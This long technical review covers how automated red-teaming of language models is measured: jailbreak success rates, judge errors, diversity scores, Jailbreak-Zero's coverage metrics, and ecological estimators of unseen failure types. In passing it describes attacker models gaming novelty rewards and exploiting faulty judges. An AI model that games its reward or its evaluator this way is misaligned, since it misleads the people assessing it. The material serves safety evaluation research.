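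The paper's headline result is that "cross-attack success" rose more than 400-fold, from 0.07% to 31.28%, but the two numbers come from different attackers against different targets. When Yun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on an ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, 31.28% of the new method's attacks still worked. When they trained it on the new method's attacks instead, 0.07% of the GFlowNet's attacks still worked. The ratio is not very informative because the smaller number is so close to zero. The 31.28% figure is more interesting, and it held up fairly well across four targets, with averages of 24% to 31%, though individual runs varied a lot.

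The extra rounds added only 6% to the training time, but they lowered the attacks' average success rate on the original, unrepaired targets from 97% with the ordinary GFlowNet to 89% with the new method.

How much each repair covers determines whether the next attacker explores new regions or only moves to the next easy one. By design, each new attacker looks for whatever is now easiest. If the repair covers only the wording of the old attacks, the easiest attack left is a rewording, and the search finds nothing new. If the repair makes the target refuse a wide range of requests, the search moves elsewhere at once, but it may miss failures that the original target had and the repaired copy does not. A developer who ships the original model would not learn about those failures.

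Ordinary attackers' example prompts tended to fall into a single hazard category, while the new method reached six of the 11 that Llama Guard 2 recognises. Diversity levelled off after five rounds. Yun and colleagues take this to mean that a few rounds are enough, but five categories were still empty. The target may not fail in those categories, or the attackers may have had no easy way to reach them.

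Even the count of six is generous. One prompt in the "specialised advice" category is a plain question about how doctors treat tetanus, and the target was marked as failing because it answered. Once a search that keeps looking for new failures runs out of real ones, it will start finding responses that the judge wrongly marks as failures.

Each round in the main comparisons both repairs the target and restarts the attacker, so the comparisons don't separate the two effects. Restarting alone might produce some of the gain, since Tava's three attackers started from different random seeds and ended with different mixtures of strategies. Running five fresh attackers against an unrepaired target would show whether it does.

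### Wording or strategy

Every novelty bonus depends on a measure of distance, and the attacker earns it by changing whatever affects that measure. In the earlier example, C became worth writing when λ exceeded 0.3. Suppose the attacker can phrase A's strategy in ten ways that the encoder places at right angles to one another. If it uses them equally, each has a mean similarity to the past of only 0.1. C is then worth writing only if 0.3 exceeds 0.6 − 0.1λ, which requires λ to be above 3, so the rewordings have made the bonus ten times weaker as a reason to try a second strategy.

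Real encoders are harder to fool than that, but attacks often score as diverse without differing much in substance. Beutel and colleagues found that attackers could raise their diversity scores by padding attacks with arbitrary text, so they added a length penalty. They also report that the novelty-bonus attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their scores. The NVIDIA researchers read attacks from their diversity-trained model and could not identify any new features. Yun and colleagues found high cosine distances among attacks that all belonged to one risk category.

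The GFlowNet results need the same caution for a different reason. Those attackers write whole requests and choose the subject themselves, so the 134 unique attacks may differ mainly in subject. That is useful information about a target, but it is a poor measure of how many strategies the attacker has.

The obvious remedy is to base the diversity reward on strategies. The best direct evidence comes from Beutel and colleagues, who rewarded attackers for varying their style. Style diversity rose from 0.38 to 0.48 on forbidden requests and from 0.50 to 0.62 on planted instructions, while success fell by seven points in both cases. Some improvement in diversity was almost certain because the same measure was used for training and evaluation, and the differences are not large compared with the variation between runs. More persuasively, Beutel and colleagues read the planted instructions and found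 that the style-trained attacker changed its approach between attempts, while the single-attempt version mostly repeated itself. But "style" here means everything except the goal, so tone and layout count as much as strategy.

A stricter version would use a classifier to label each attack's strategy and reward rare labels. In the example, all ten phrasings of A would share a label, and the threshold for λ would drop back to 0.3. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* comes close to this with its grid of risk categories and styles.

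There are good reasons to doubt this approach, though. The classifier cannot reward a strategy missing from its list, and an attacker can learn to imitate the surface signs of a strategy just as it learns to exploit a judge. Strategy names can also hide a loss of variety within a family, as they did in one of Tava's runs. And the attackers that ignored their goals show that training can favor an easier reward over a carefully defined one when both are available.

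One definition treats two attacks as the same strategy if training the target to refuse one also stops the other. It needs neither strategy names nor an encoder. The attacker gets no reward for rewording an attack unless the training failed to cover the new wording, which the developer would want to know anyway. However, the definition is only as good as the training. If the target learned to refuse everything, all attacks would count as one strategy.

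## Measuring success and diversity

Papers on automated red-teaming usually summarize an attacker with two numbers, a success rate and a diversity score. Either number can vary widely for the same attacks, depending on how researchers count attempts, which judge they use and how they define "different".

### Why two success rates may not be comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues liken the problem to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The new drug could look better even if it did nothing. Their main example is a 2023 paper, which reported that a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama-2-13B-Chat, while GCG succeeded on 31%. The comparison used one reply per request for GCG. For Generation Exploitation it used 392, eight under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words, and the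 judge ruled on the most promising one. If a request draws a forbidden reply only 1% of the time, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one.

Even a small number of repeated attempts can greatly raise the measured success rate. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability ρ, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − ρ)^N. An attack that succeeds on 4% of attempts therefore succeeds at least once in 8 attempts 28% of the time, and at least once in 50 attempts 87% of the time. A paper could truthfully report 4%, 28% or 87% as the attack success rate.

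Chouldechova and colleagues recommend sending the unaltered request many times as a baseline. When they tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with its word choices set to be very random, 83% of 160 requests succeeded at least once in 50 tries. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model with about as many tries, and most were below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but repetition alone may explain much of what those methods seemed to achieve.

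The formula works for a single attack with a known success rate, but not for an average success rate across many attacks. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 4% of single attempts across 100 objectives. If every objective has a 4% chance per attempt, 50 attempts at each should succeed on about 87 of them. If four objectives always succeed and 96 never do, 50 attempts still succeed on only four. Success rates vary widely between real attacks. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and sent each one 50 times to a GPT-4o target. Many success rates were close to zero, but another group succeeded much more often.

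Success rates also depend on the objectives. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests, they found that many were not clearly harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that one was clearly prohibited by OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Models in the earlier study had complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 requests without any attack, which is weak evidence of danger if many of the requests were harmless. Comparing success rates between categories can also mislead, because one category's requests may be easier to fulfil than another's.

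The third source of trouble is the judge. If α is the true failure rate, the expected reported rate is

(share of true failures caught) × α + (share of other replies wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

Suppose two targets each fail half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each target's replies correctly. On the first target, it catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of the other replies, for a reported failure rate of 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, for a reported failure rate of 60%. The second target looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

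Changing the judge can even reverse which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when judged by fixed rules. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target and each attack method.

### When most reported failures are false

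Judge errors distort results most when true failures are rare. Suppose 2% of a target's replies are true failures, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 3% of the rest. Among 10,000 replies, the judge catches 180 of the 200 true failures and wrongly flags 294 of the other 9,800. About 62% of its 474 reported failures are therefore false, even though it classifies about 97% of all replies correctly.

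An adaptive search then learns from those verdicts. For example, one tactic might cause true failures 5% of the time, while another causes none but draws odd replies, which the judge flags 10% of the time. With the error rates above, the judge reports failures on about 7.4% of the first tactic's attempts. The search would therefore favour the second tactic, even though it causes no true failures.

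False reports of success also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a target never fails but the judge wrongly flags 3% of its replies independently, then after 50 attempts per objective, about 78% of objectives will have at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this pattern with Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false reports.

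Their correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported failures that are real. In the example above, 4.74% × 0.38 gives 1.8%, close to the true 2%. The correction cannot recover the 20 failures the judge missed. It also requires people to check some of the flagged replies for each pairing of attack and target, because precision varies from one pairing to another.

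Using several judges should reduce false reports, and *AdversaBench* (2026) confirms failures with a panel of three plus a tiebreaker. If three judges had the error rates above and erred independently, a majority vote would cut the share of false reports from 62% to about 12%. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some requests that judges consistently got wrong while agreeing almost unanimously, so the gain is probably smaller. Judges in that study did little better than chance overall, though its sample of already flagged replies contained few plain refusals.

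Attacks wrongly judged successful can also distort diversity scores. If 62% of the attacks in a "successful" set never worked, the set may look varied mainly because the judge makes many kinds of mistakes.

### Five scores for eight sentences

Suppose two programs each write four harmless sentences. The paraphrase list contains:

- Water the roses.
- Give those flowers a drink.
- Who won last night's match?
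- Which team came out on top yesterday evening?

The rose list contains:

- Please water the red roses.
- Please prune the red roses.
- Please paint the red roses.
- Please sell the red roses.

The oldest scores count shared n-grams, which are runs of n words. For two texts, the n-gram distance is

1 − (n-grams in both) / (n-grams in either).

With n = 2, no two sentences in the paraphrase list share a pair of adjacent words, so every distance is 1. Any two sentences in the rose list have six distinct pairs between them and share two, "the red" and "red roses", so every distance is 0.67. Self-BLEU is a related score that compares each text with all the others.

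Embedding distance measures how much sentences differ in meaning. Suppose a sentence encoder yields a cosine similarity of 0.9 for paraphrases, 0 for unrelated sentences, and 0.5 for any two sentences in the rose list. The mean distance is then 0.70 for the paraphrase list and 0.50 for the rose list.

*The Vendi Score* (2022) uses the same similarities to estimate how many different items a set contains. The program puts the similarities of all n texts in a grid, K, and divides it by n. It then computes the grid's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_n, which sum to 1 and show how much of the set lies along each independent direction. The score is

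exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i).

For n texts, the Vendi score ranges from 1, when they are all identical, to n, when they are all unrelated. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) interprets a score of v as meaning that the set is as diverse as v completely dissimilar items. The paraphrase list has eigenvalues of 0.475, 0.475, 0.025 and 0.025, and scores 2.4. The rose list has one eigenvalue of 0.625 and three of 0.125, and scores 2.9.

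Finally, a program can count groups of texts. It can link texts whose similarity exceeds a cut-off and count the resulting clusters, or sort texts into a fixed list of categories, such as gardening and sport.

| Score | Paraphrase list | Rose list | More varied list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean two-word distance | 1.00 | 0.67 | Paraphrase |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.70 | 0.50 | Paraphrase |
| Vendi score | 2.4 | 2.9 | Rose |
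| Clusters, cut-off 0.8 | 2 | 4 | Rose |
| Clusters, cut-off 0.4 | 2 | 1 | Paraphrase |
| Subject categories | 2 | 1 | Paraphrase |

These results are all correct. The paraphrase list covers two subjects but contains only two distinct requests, while the rose list contains four requests on one subject. The Vendi score and the mean distance use the same similarities but disagree because a few very large distances can raise the mean even when the list has few distinct items. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) prefers the Vendi score for this reason. The Vendi score also reveals repetition in a list of fifty copies each of two unrelated attacks, where it is exactly 2 while the mean distance is a respectable 0.51.

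Diversity measures also disagree in real experiments. Tava's embedding distances fell while a three-word measure barely changed. Shelar and Desell sorted the same prompts into species using either embeddings or a test of implication, and one method gave 167 species while the other gave ten.

Red-teaming papers still measure diversity largely by wording. *PersonaTeaming* uses the overlap of single words as its main diversity score, to match earlier work. *VERA-V* (2025), an attack on models that read images, concludes from self-BLEU scores of about 0.44 that its attacker has not collapsed. That inference is weak because a list of paraphrases can pass such a test even when half of its sentences are redundant. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) examines the same issue in solutions to mathematics problems, where different phrasing can hide a single approach.

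### Testing the measures themselves

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets whose diversity they controlled. They distinguished three properties: variety (how many groups a set contains), balance (how evenly its items are spread over those groups) and disparity (how far apart the groups are). For each property they built sequences of five sets with 10,000 items each, first from artificial points and then from Wikipedia sentences, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly.

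No measure responded to only one of the three properties. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular choice, did well on artificial points, but its average rank correlation fell by about half on real sentences. The Vendi score did better on all three properties, and graph entropy, which first links the texts into a network, did best overall. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all.

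This is a problem for red-teaming, where much of the evidence for narrowing, including Tava's, uses that measure. It does not invalidate that evidence, because the sentences came from encyclopaedia articles on many topics, while Tava compared attacks on the same objective. Mean distance also did reasonably well on variety and balance with a different encoder, Qwen3. Still, the result is a good reason to check any important finding with a second measure and a second encoder. The encoder also has to capture the right property, since one trained to recognise style could not rank the sets by topic.

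Balance matters for category counts as well. If 100 failures fall into five categories as 96, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the count of categories is the same as for an even split. *ASPIRE* (2026), a system for testing agents, adds the Gini–Simpson index, the chance that two randomly drawn failures belong to different categories:

1 − Σ p_k²,

where p_k is the share of failures in category k. The even split scores 0.80 and the lopsided one 0.08.

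### Jailbreak-Zero and its trade-offs

Most benchmarks give the attacker a list of specific forbidden requests. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead gives it a safety policy, such as a definition of non-violent crime, and lets it invent requests that would break that policy. Because the attacker chooses its own subjects, the paper measures three things besides success.

Risk coverage is the share of policies on which the attacker succeeds often enough. With P policies, L languages and x_{p,l} unique successes for each combination, it is

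(1/PL) Σ_p Σ_l [x_{p,l} > N],

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Hu and colleagues set N at a tenth of the attempts. A prompt counts as unique if its two-word overlap with every earlier success is below a third.

Semantic diversity is the average number of topics per policy. For each policy, an encoder and a clustering program sort up to 1,000 successful prompts into clusters, and each cluster counts as one topic.

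Fidelity measures how closely the attacker's prompts resemble those of real users. It is based on perplexity, which is high for a text when a language model assigns low probability to its words. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on real prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots, then divided the perplexity of real prompts by that of the attacker's prompts. A fidelity of 0.5 means that the attacker's prompts have twice the perplexity of real ones. Prompts score higher when they resemble those of users in general, who may write quite differently from people trying to misuse a model.

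The main experiment used 14 policies and English prompts, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target. The attacker was Gemma 3 27B, either untrained or trained to prefer prompts that had succeeded.

| Attacker | Policies covered | Success rate | Topics per policy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, told to avoid an earlier topic | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
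| Trained on successes | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained with near-duplicates removed | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained on successes and realistic prompts | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained with both changes | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training on successes alone more than doubled the success rate but reduced fidelity and the number of topics. Removing near-duplicates from the training data nearly doubled the number of topics but lowered the success rate by about four points and the number of policies by one. Favouring realistic prompts raised fidelity but produced the fewest topics. The attacker trained with both changes beat the untrained one on every measure, though it succeeded less often than the one trained on successes alone.

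Hu and colleagues describe their method as Pareto-optimal, which would mean that no measure could improve without another getting worse. The table supports only the weaker claim that no other version they tried beats the combined one on every measure.

The topic counts depend on how close two prompts must be to share a cluster. Hu and colleagues varied this setting and got different counts, but the attacker trained without near-duplicates always covered more topics than the one trained on all successes. The counts also depend on how many prompts succeed, because an attacker with fewer than 1,000 successful prompts has only those counted. This probably lowered the untrained attacker's count, so training on successes may have narrowed the topics by more than the measured fall from 196 to 182.

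*Jailbreak-Zero* also reports two kinds of success rate that can differ widely. Its headline rate, 99.5% against GPT-4o, is the share of requests for which at least one of 30 selected prompts works. The rates in the table are the share of prompts for which the judge flags all five of the target's replies. A prompt that works half the time would pass the five-reply test about 3% of the time, but at least one of 30 such prompts would almost certainly work.

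### One success or a thousand

A simpler measure of coverage is how many categories in a fixed list the search has hit. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses six categories and counts each as covered once its most severe finding passes a threshold. *AutoPI* likewise counts a category in its list of attack techniques as covered after one successful attack, and recommends reporting this coverage alongside the success rate.

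Counting the categories covered can reveal a narrowing that the number of findings and the diversity score do not show. Wei and colleagues' full system found 47 weaknesses in GPT-OSS-20B across all six categories, with a diversity score of 0.81. Without the requirement to cover the categories, it found 44 weaknesses in only two of them, with a diversity score of 0.78.

A category count sets a very low bar because one success is enough to cover a policy. Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts on each of 14 policies and succeeds once on each. The category count is 100%, while the *Jailbreak-Zero* score is 0%. If the attacker instead succeeds 1,001 times on seven policies and 999 times on the other seven, the category count is still 100% and the *Jailbreak-Zero* score is 50%.

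Judge errors make a single success even less informative. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies, 100 attempts in a category have a 95% chance of producing at least one false success. A perfectly safe target would have about a 75% chance of appearing to fail in all six categories, so people need to check the findings behind a category count. The *Jailbreak-Zero* rule is much harder to trigger by accident, but it misses rare failures, and a rare failure in a category such as indiscriminate weapons could matter more than a thousand in defamation. The category count is better for finding any sign of weakness, while the stricter score is better for comparing how easily targets fail. Such a comparison has to hold either the attacker or the target fixed, because a better attacker and a less safe target can both raise the score.

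Both scores treat categories one at a time. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes planted instructions by nine properties with two possible values each, which gives 18 values and 512 combinations. Two attacks with opposite values on every property would cover all 18 values but only two combinations. The paper therefore checks pairs of properties, and by that measure the same two attacks would cover 72 of the 144 possible pairings of values. It finds that even large benchmarks leave many pairings untested.

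### What a diversity claim has to state

For a claim that a run found diverse failures to mean something, the report of the run needs to state:

- **Which attacks it scored.** A score for all attempts can hide repetition among the successes, which were more alike in every batch that Tava measured. The report should also give its rule for discarding invalid attacks. Tava keeps only those of at least 20 and fewer than 1,500 characters that do not open with a stock refusal.
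- **How many attacks it scored.** Cluster counts and Vendi scores tend to rise with the size of the set, so a fair comparison uses random samples of equal size. Otherwise an attacker with 950 successes has an advantage over one with 75.
- **What counted as a success.** This includes the objectives, the number of attempts at each, the query budget, and the judge's error rates on replies from this target to this attacker, as checked by people.
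- **How it measured difference.** The formula alone is not enough. The encoder and any cut-off can change the result, and so can the choice between comparing attacks on one objective and comparing them across all objectives.
- **What it compared the score with.** A mean distance of 0.6 is hard to interpret without a reference, such as the untrained attacker's distance that Tava uses. A random search with the same budget would be another useful reference, and several runs would show how much of a difference is luck.
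- **Which categories it searched and how hard.** A coverage figure needs the full list of categories, the number of successes that counts as a hit, and the number of attempts in each category. Ten failed attempts and ten thousand failed attempts both leave a category empty, but only the larger number is much evidence that failures there are rare.

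## Estimating how many failures remain unseen

Calculating coverage requires a complete list of failure types, which nobody has for most targets. A tester who has found 40 types may want to know whether the target has 45 or 400. Ecologists face the same problem when they survey a forest, because their traps never catch every species there. They use how often they caught each observed species to estimate how many species they missed.

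### What the rare types reveal

Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell a story from the early 1940s. The naturalist Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. The answer, in a version that Good and Toulmin later improved, alternately adds and subtracts the counts:

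118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … + 6 = 75.

Species seen only once or twice in a survey indicate how much of the population is rare enough to miss. Common species provide almost no information about this, because any survey would find them.

Suppose a red team has 1,000 successful attacks that fall into 40 failure types. Twelve types appear once (singletons) and eight appear twice (doubletons). Assume for now that the attacks are independent draws from a source that never changes.

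The Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking wartime codes, gives the probability that the next success belongs to an unseen type. With f₁ singletons among n successes, it is

f₁/n = 12/1,000 = 1.2%.

To see why, we can set aside one of the 1,000 attacks at random and check whether its type appears among the other 999. The type will be missing only if the attack is one of the 12 singletons, which has a 1.2% chance. The next attack has nearly the same chance of being a new type, because its type would have to be missing from 1,000 earlier attacks instead of 999.

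At that rate, the tester should need about 83 more successes to see a new type, or about 420 queries if one attempt in five succeeds. The estimated rate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.2% under a standard approximation. Better formulas reduce the error only modestly. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used a genetic algorithm to search for improved estimators, and the mean squared error of those estimators was still about 80% of Good–Turing's.

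The 1.2% is a share of successes and doesn't say how many types make it up. For that, the statistician Anne Chao proposed an estimator now called Chao1. With S types seen and f₂ doubletons, it is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂) = 40 + 0.999 × 144/16 ≈ 49.

This suggests at least nine unseen types. Chao intended the formula as a lower bound, because the same counts could occur with far more unseen types. Suppose the target also has 1,200 very rare types, each responsible for one success in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 12 of them, nearly all seen once, so they could account for all the singletons in the example. The other 1,188 or so would remain unseen, and Chao1 would still give 49.

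The estimate also depends heavily on a few types. If each of the eight doubletons turned up a third time, f₂ would be zero. The formula for that case replaces f₁²/(2f₂) with f₁(f₁ − 1)/2, which would raise the estimate to about 106.

The same counts can predict the return on further searching. If f₀ is the estimated number of unseen types, a formula by Shen, Chao and Feng predicts that m more successes will reveal

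f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁/(nf₀ + f₁))^m]

of them. With f₀ = 9, another 1,000 successes should reveal six or seven new types. Predictions much further ahead are unreliable. Good and Toulmin's method works for up to one more sample of the same size. Orlitsky and colleagues extended the range to a multiple that grows with the logarithm of n, and proved that no method can do better for every possible population.

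Misjudged attacks can distort all of these figures. If six of the 12 singletons are odd replies that the judge wrongly flagged, removing them halves the Good–Turing estimate to 0.6% and lowers Chao1 from 49 to 36. A finer rule for grouping failures tends to create more singletons, which raises both estimates. Ecologists have the same problem. In one test, experts were right only about 60% of the time when asked whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee.

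### How an adaptive search distorts the counts

An adaptive search violates both assumptions because its attacks depend on earlier results and the probability of each failure type changes as the search learns. The table shows the results of the two estimators for the original example and three invented searches.

| Sample | Successes | Types seen | Singletons | Doubletons | Good–Turing | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
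| Independent draws | 1,000 | 40 | 12 | 8 | 1.2% | 49 |
| The same, plus 9,000 repeats of common types | 10,000 | 40 | 12 | 8 | 0.12% | 49 |
| Latest attacks from a converged attacker | 1,000 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 5 |
| Archive with one attack in each of 100 cells | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% | about 5,000 |

The 9,000 repeats cut the Good–Turing estimate by a factor of ten but provide no information about rare types. A bandit algorithm that has converged on one arm could easily produce such a sample.

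Once a trained attacker has converged, every type of failure it finds may appear at least twice in the sample. When no type appears exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen probability mass is zero, and the Chao1 estimate of the total number of types equals the number already seen. These estimates may be roughly right about what this attacker will produce next, but they could badly underestimate the target's remaining failures, because the attacker may have stopped writing attacks that would expose other types.

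The archive has the opposite problem because it stores only one attack per cell. Every type is therefore a singleton, and Chao1 estimates about 5,000 types in a grid that has room for only 100. A reward for new types would also raise the estimates by discouraging repeats. Neither estimator distinguishes a rare type from one that seldom appears because the search avoids repeats.

### What happened in software fuzzing

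*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the ecologists' estimators to fuzzing. A test input corresponds to a trapped animal, and its species is the path it takes through the program's code. Böhme also showed how Good–Turing could give an upper bound on the risk of an undiscovered bug. If no input has crashed the program, any species that causes a crash must still be unseen. The chance that the next input causes a crash therefore can't exceed the chance that it belongs to an unseen species, which Good–Turing estimates.

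That argument assumes the fuzzer's sampling doesn't change, but AFL, the fuzzer in the experiments, adapts by building on inputs that reached new code. Böhme ran a modified AFL ten times on each of six programs, for 100 hours per run.

In a separate run on an image library, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours, and 447 paths had each been reached by only one input. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would find a new path was seven in a million, and the Chao1 estimate of the share of reachable paths already found was 78%. After 24 hours, the estimated chance was below one in a million and the estimated share was 98%. The run ended after a week with 5,392 paths found, out of an estimated 5,408.

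The average error of Chao1 fell below 10% within 12 hours for four of the six programs and within 48 hours for the other two. These figures may understate the true error, because the estimates were compared with the estimated total at 100 hours rather than a known total. For libxml2, a library that reads XML files, the figures at 48 hours imply a total of about 9,900 paths. When Böhme continued those runs to 800 hours, they found an average of 10,846.

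Adaptive sampling also produced false plateaus. In the image library, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 shortly before the sixth hour. The fuzzer then quickly found many more, and the estimated share of paths found dropped steeply. Böhme calls the underlying problem adaptive sampling bias and argues that it fades because AFL changes its sampling when it discovers something. As discoveries become rarer, AFL behaves more and more like a fuzzer that doesn't adapt.

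There is little reason to expect this from a trained attacker. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker after each batch, whether or not the batch contains a new failure type. AFL's adaptation also mostly makes undiscovered paths easier to reach, whereas training can make an attacker's rare attacks even rarer. If the attacker does stop changing, it may do so only after it has narrowed the range of attacks it tries.

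Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in adaptive campaigns, where the chance of finding a given error rises over time. They proposed two new classes of estimator to address this.

Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, questioned whether the plateaus exist. They examined week-long campaigns by 11 fuzzers on 32 programs and plotted the code reached against the logarithm of time. The plot clearly levelled off for only one program. For 22 programs it was a straight line, which means that each tenfold increase in time added roughly the same amount of new code. On an ordinary time scale, such a curve looks as if it is flattening. For programs whose true limit was unknown, all seven estimators they tested predicted maximums that the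 fuzzers later exceeded.

*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) tries to correct the bias by using data from an adaptive campaign to simulate non-adaptive ones, then extrapolating from those.

Good–Turing can also overestimate the probability of a discovery when one test reveals many types at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth run of a program enters a new region with about 1,000 pieces of code. The number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the estimated probability becomes 10.21, above the maximum of 1. They instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton. Three of the hundred do, which gives 3%. On real programs, the median error of their estimator was a fifth of Good–Turing's. A red team would need the same correction if it let one reply count towards several failure types, as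 a long harmful answer might.

### Comparing two searches

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two searches rather than how often each type appears. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one search finds 40 failure types and another finds 30, with 15 types in common. The second search found 15 of the first one's 40 types, or 37.5%. If it was equally likely to find any other type, its 30 types should also be 37.5% of the total, which gives

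40 × 30/15 = 80.

Together the searches found 55 different types, so about 25 remain unseen. The estimated total is sensitive to the overlap. It would be 100 with 12 shared types and 67 with 18.

This method has an advantage for adaptive searches because it counts a type once whether a search found it once or 10,000 times, so repetition can't lower the estimate as it does with Good–Turing. But the two searches must be independent, and no type can be easier than others for both searches to find. Suppose the target actually has 125 types, of which 25 are easy to find and 100 are hard.

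| | Easy types (25) | Hard types (100) | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 80%, or 20 | 20%, or 20 | 40 |
| Second search | 60%, or 15 | 15%, or 15 | 30 |
| Found by both | 12 | 3 | 15 |

The totals are the same as before, so the estimate is still 80, which is 45 too low. Both searches favour the easy types, and the resulting overlap makes their combined results look more complete than they are.

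Most pairs of automated searches probably have this problem, because a search optimized for success concentrates where success is easy. Two runs of one method with different random seeds share an attacker model, a reward and a judge. A gradient search and a team of human testers would have less in common, but their estimate could be too high. If each can find only types that the other can't, there is no overlap and the formula divides by zero. The estimate also leaves out any type that neither search could ever find.

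### After many attempts with no failure

Sometimes a search finds no failures at all. If each of n independent attempts fails to break the target, and the true chance of breaking it is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 attempts without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. After ten attempts the exact limit is 26%, and after 10,000 it is 0.03%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million attempts.

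Even a low upper limit on the failure rate can allow many failures. At a rate of 0.3%, a million similar requests would produce 3,000. If the judge detects only three-quarters of failures, the limit rises from 3/n to 4/n.

For independent tests, the 3/n bound can be much tighter than Good–Turing's. In Böhme's example, an image library had processed 124.8 million inputs without a crash after 24 hours. The 3/n bound on its crash rate would be 2.4 in 100 million, about 30 times lower than the Good–Turing figure for new paths. Good–Turing is also useful there because it shows whether the fuzzer is still reaching new behaviour.

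The bound doesn't apply to an ordinary adaptive search because the attempts are not independent. A thousand light rewordings of a failed attack may add little evidence beyond the original failure. Even when attempts are independent, the bound depends on the attacker as well as the target. Yin and colleagues' directly trained attackers failed in 560 cases against GPT-5.6-Luna. If those cases were treated as independent, the bound would put the success rate below about 0.5%, yet an attacker first trained on easier models succeeded on most cases.

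Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) adds that any statistical guarantee covers only the failures that the test can recognise. No number of clean results can rule out a kind of failure that the judge doesn't detect.

### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how close each query came to producing the unwanted behaviour, which a count of zero failures doesn't show. They call this the query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled reply shows the behaviour.

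The aim is to use a few hundred queries to forecast the worst of many thousands. Let p be a query's elicitation probability, and define its score as

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, extreme value theory suggests that for large n

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

where *a* is negative. (The paper's printed solution has the wrong sign on b.) The program fits this line to the ten highest scores in the small sample and extends it. It then converts the result back into a probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

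In practice, −log p for the worst query in n shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose it is 12 for the worst query in 100 and 9 for the worst in 1,000. The factor is 0.75, so the forecasts continue as follows:

| Queries | −log p | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.012% |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 0.12% |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 0.63% |

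The small sample could easily contain no failures, but the trend in its near misses predicts a query that fails more than once in 200 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. To save compute, the main experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful reply, which takes a single pass through the model. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the actual results.

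For the worst query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method, and underestimates give developers false confidence.

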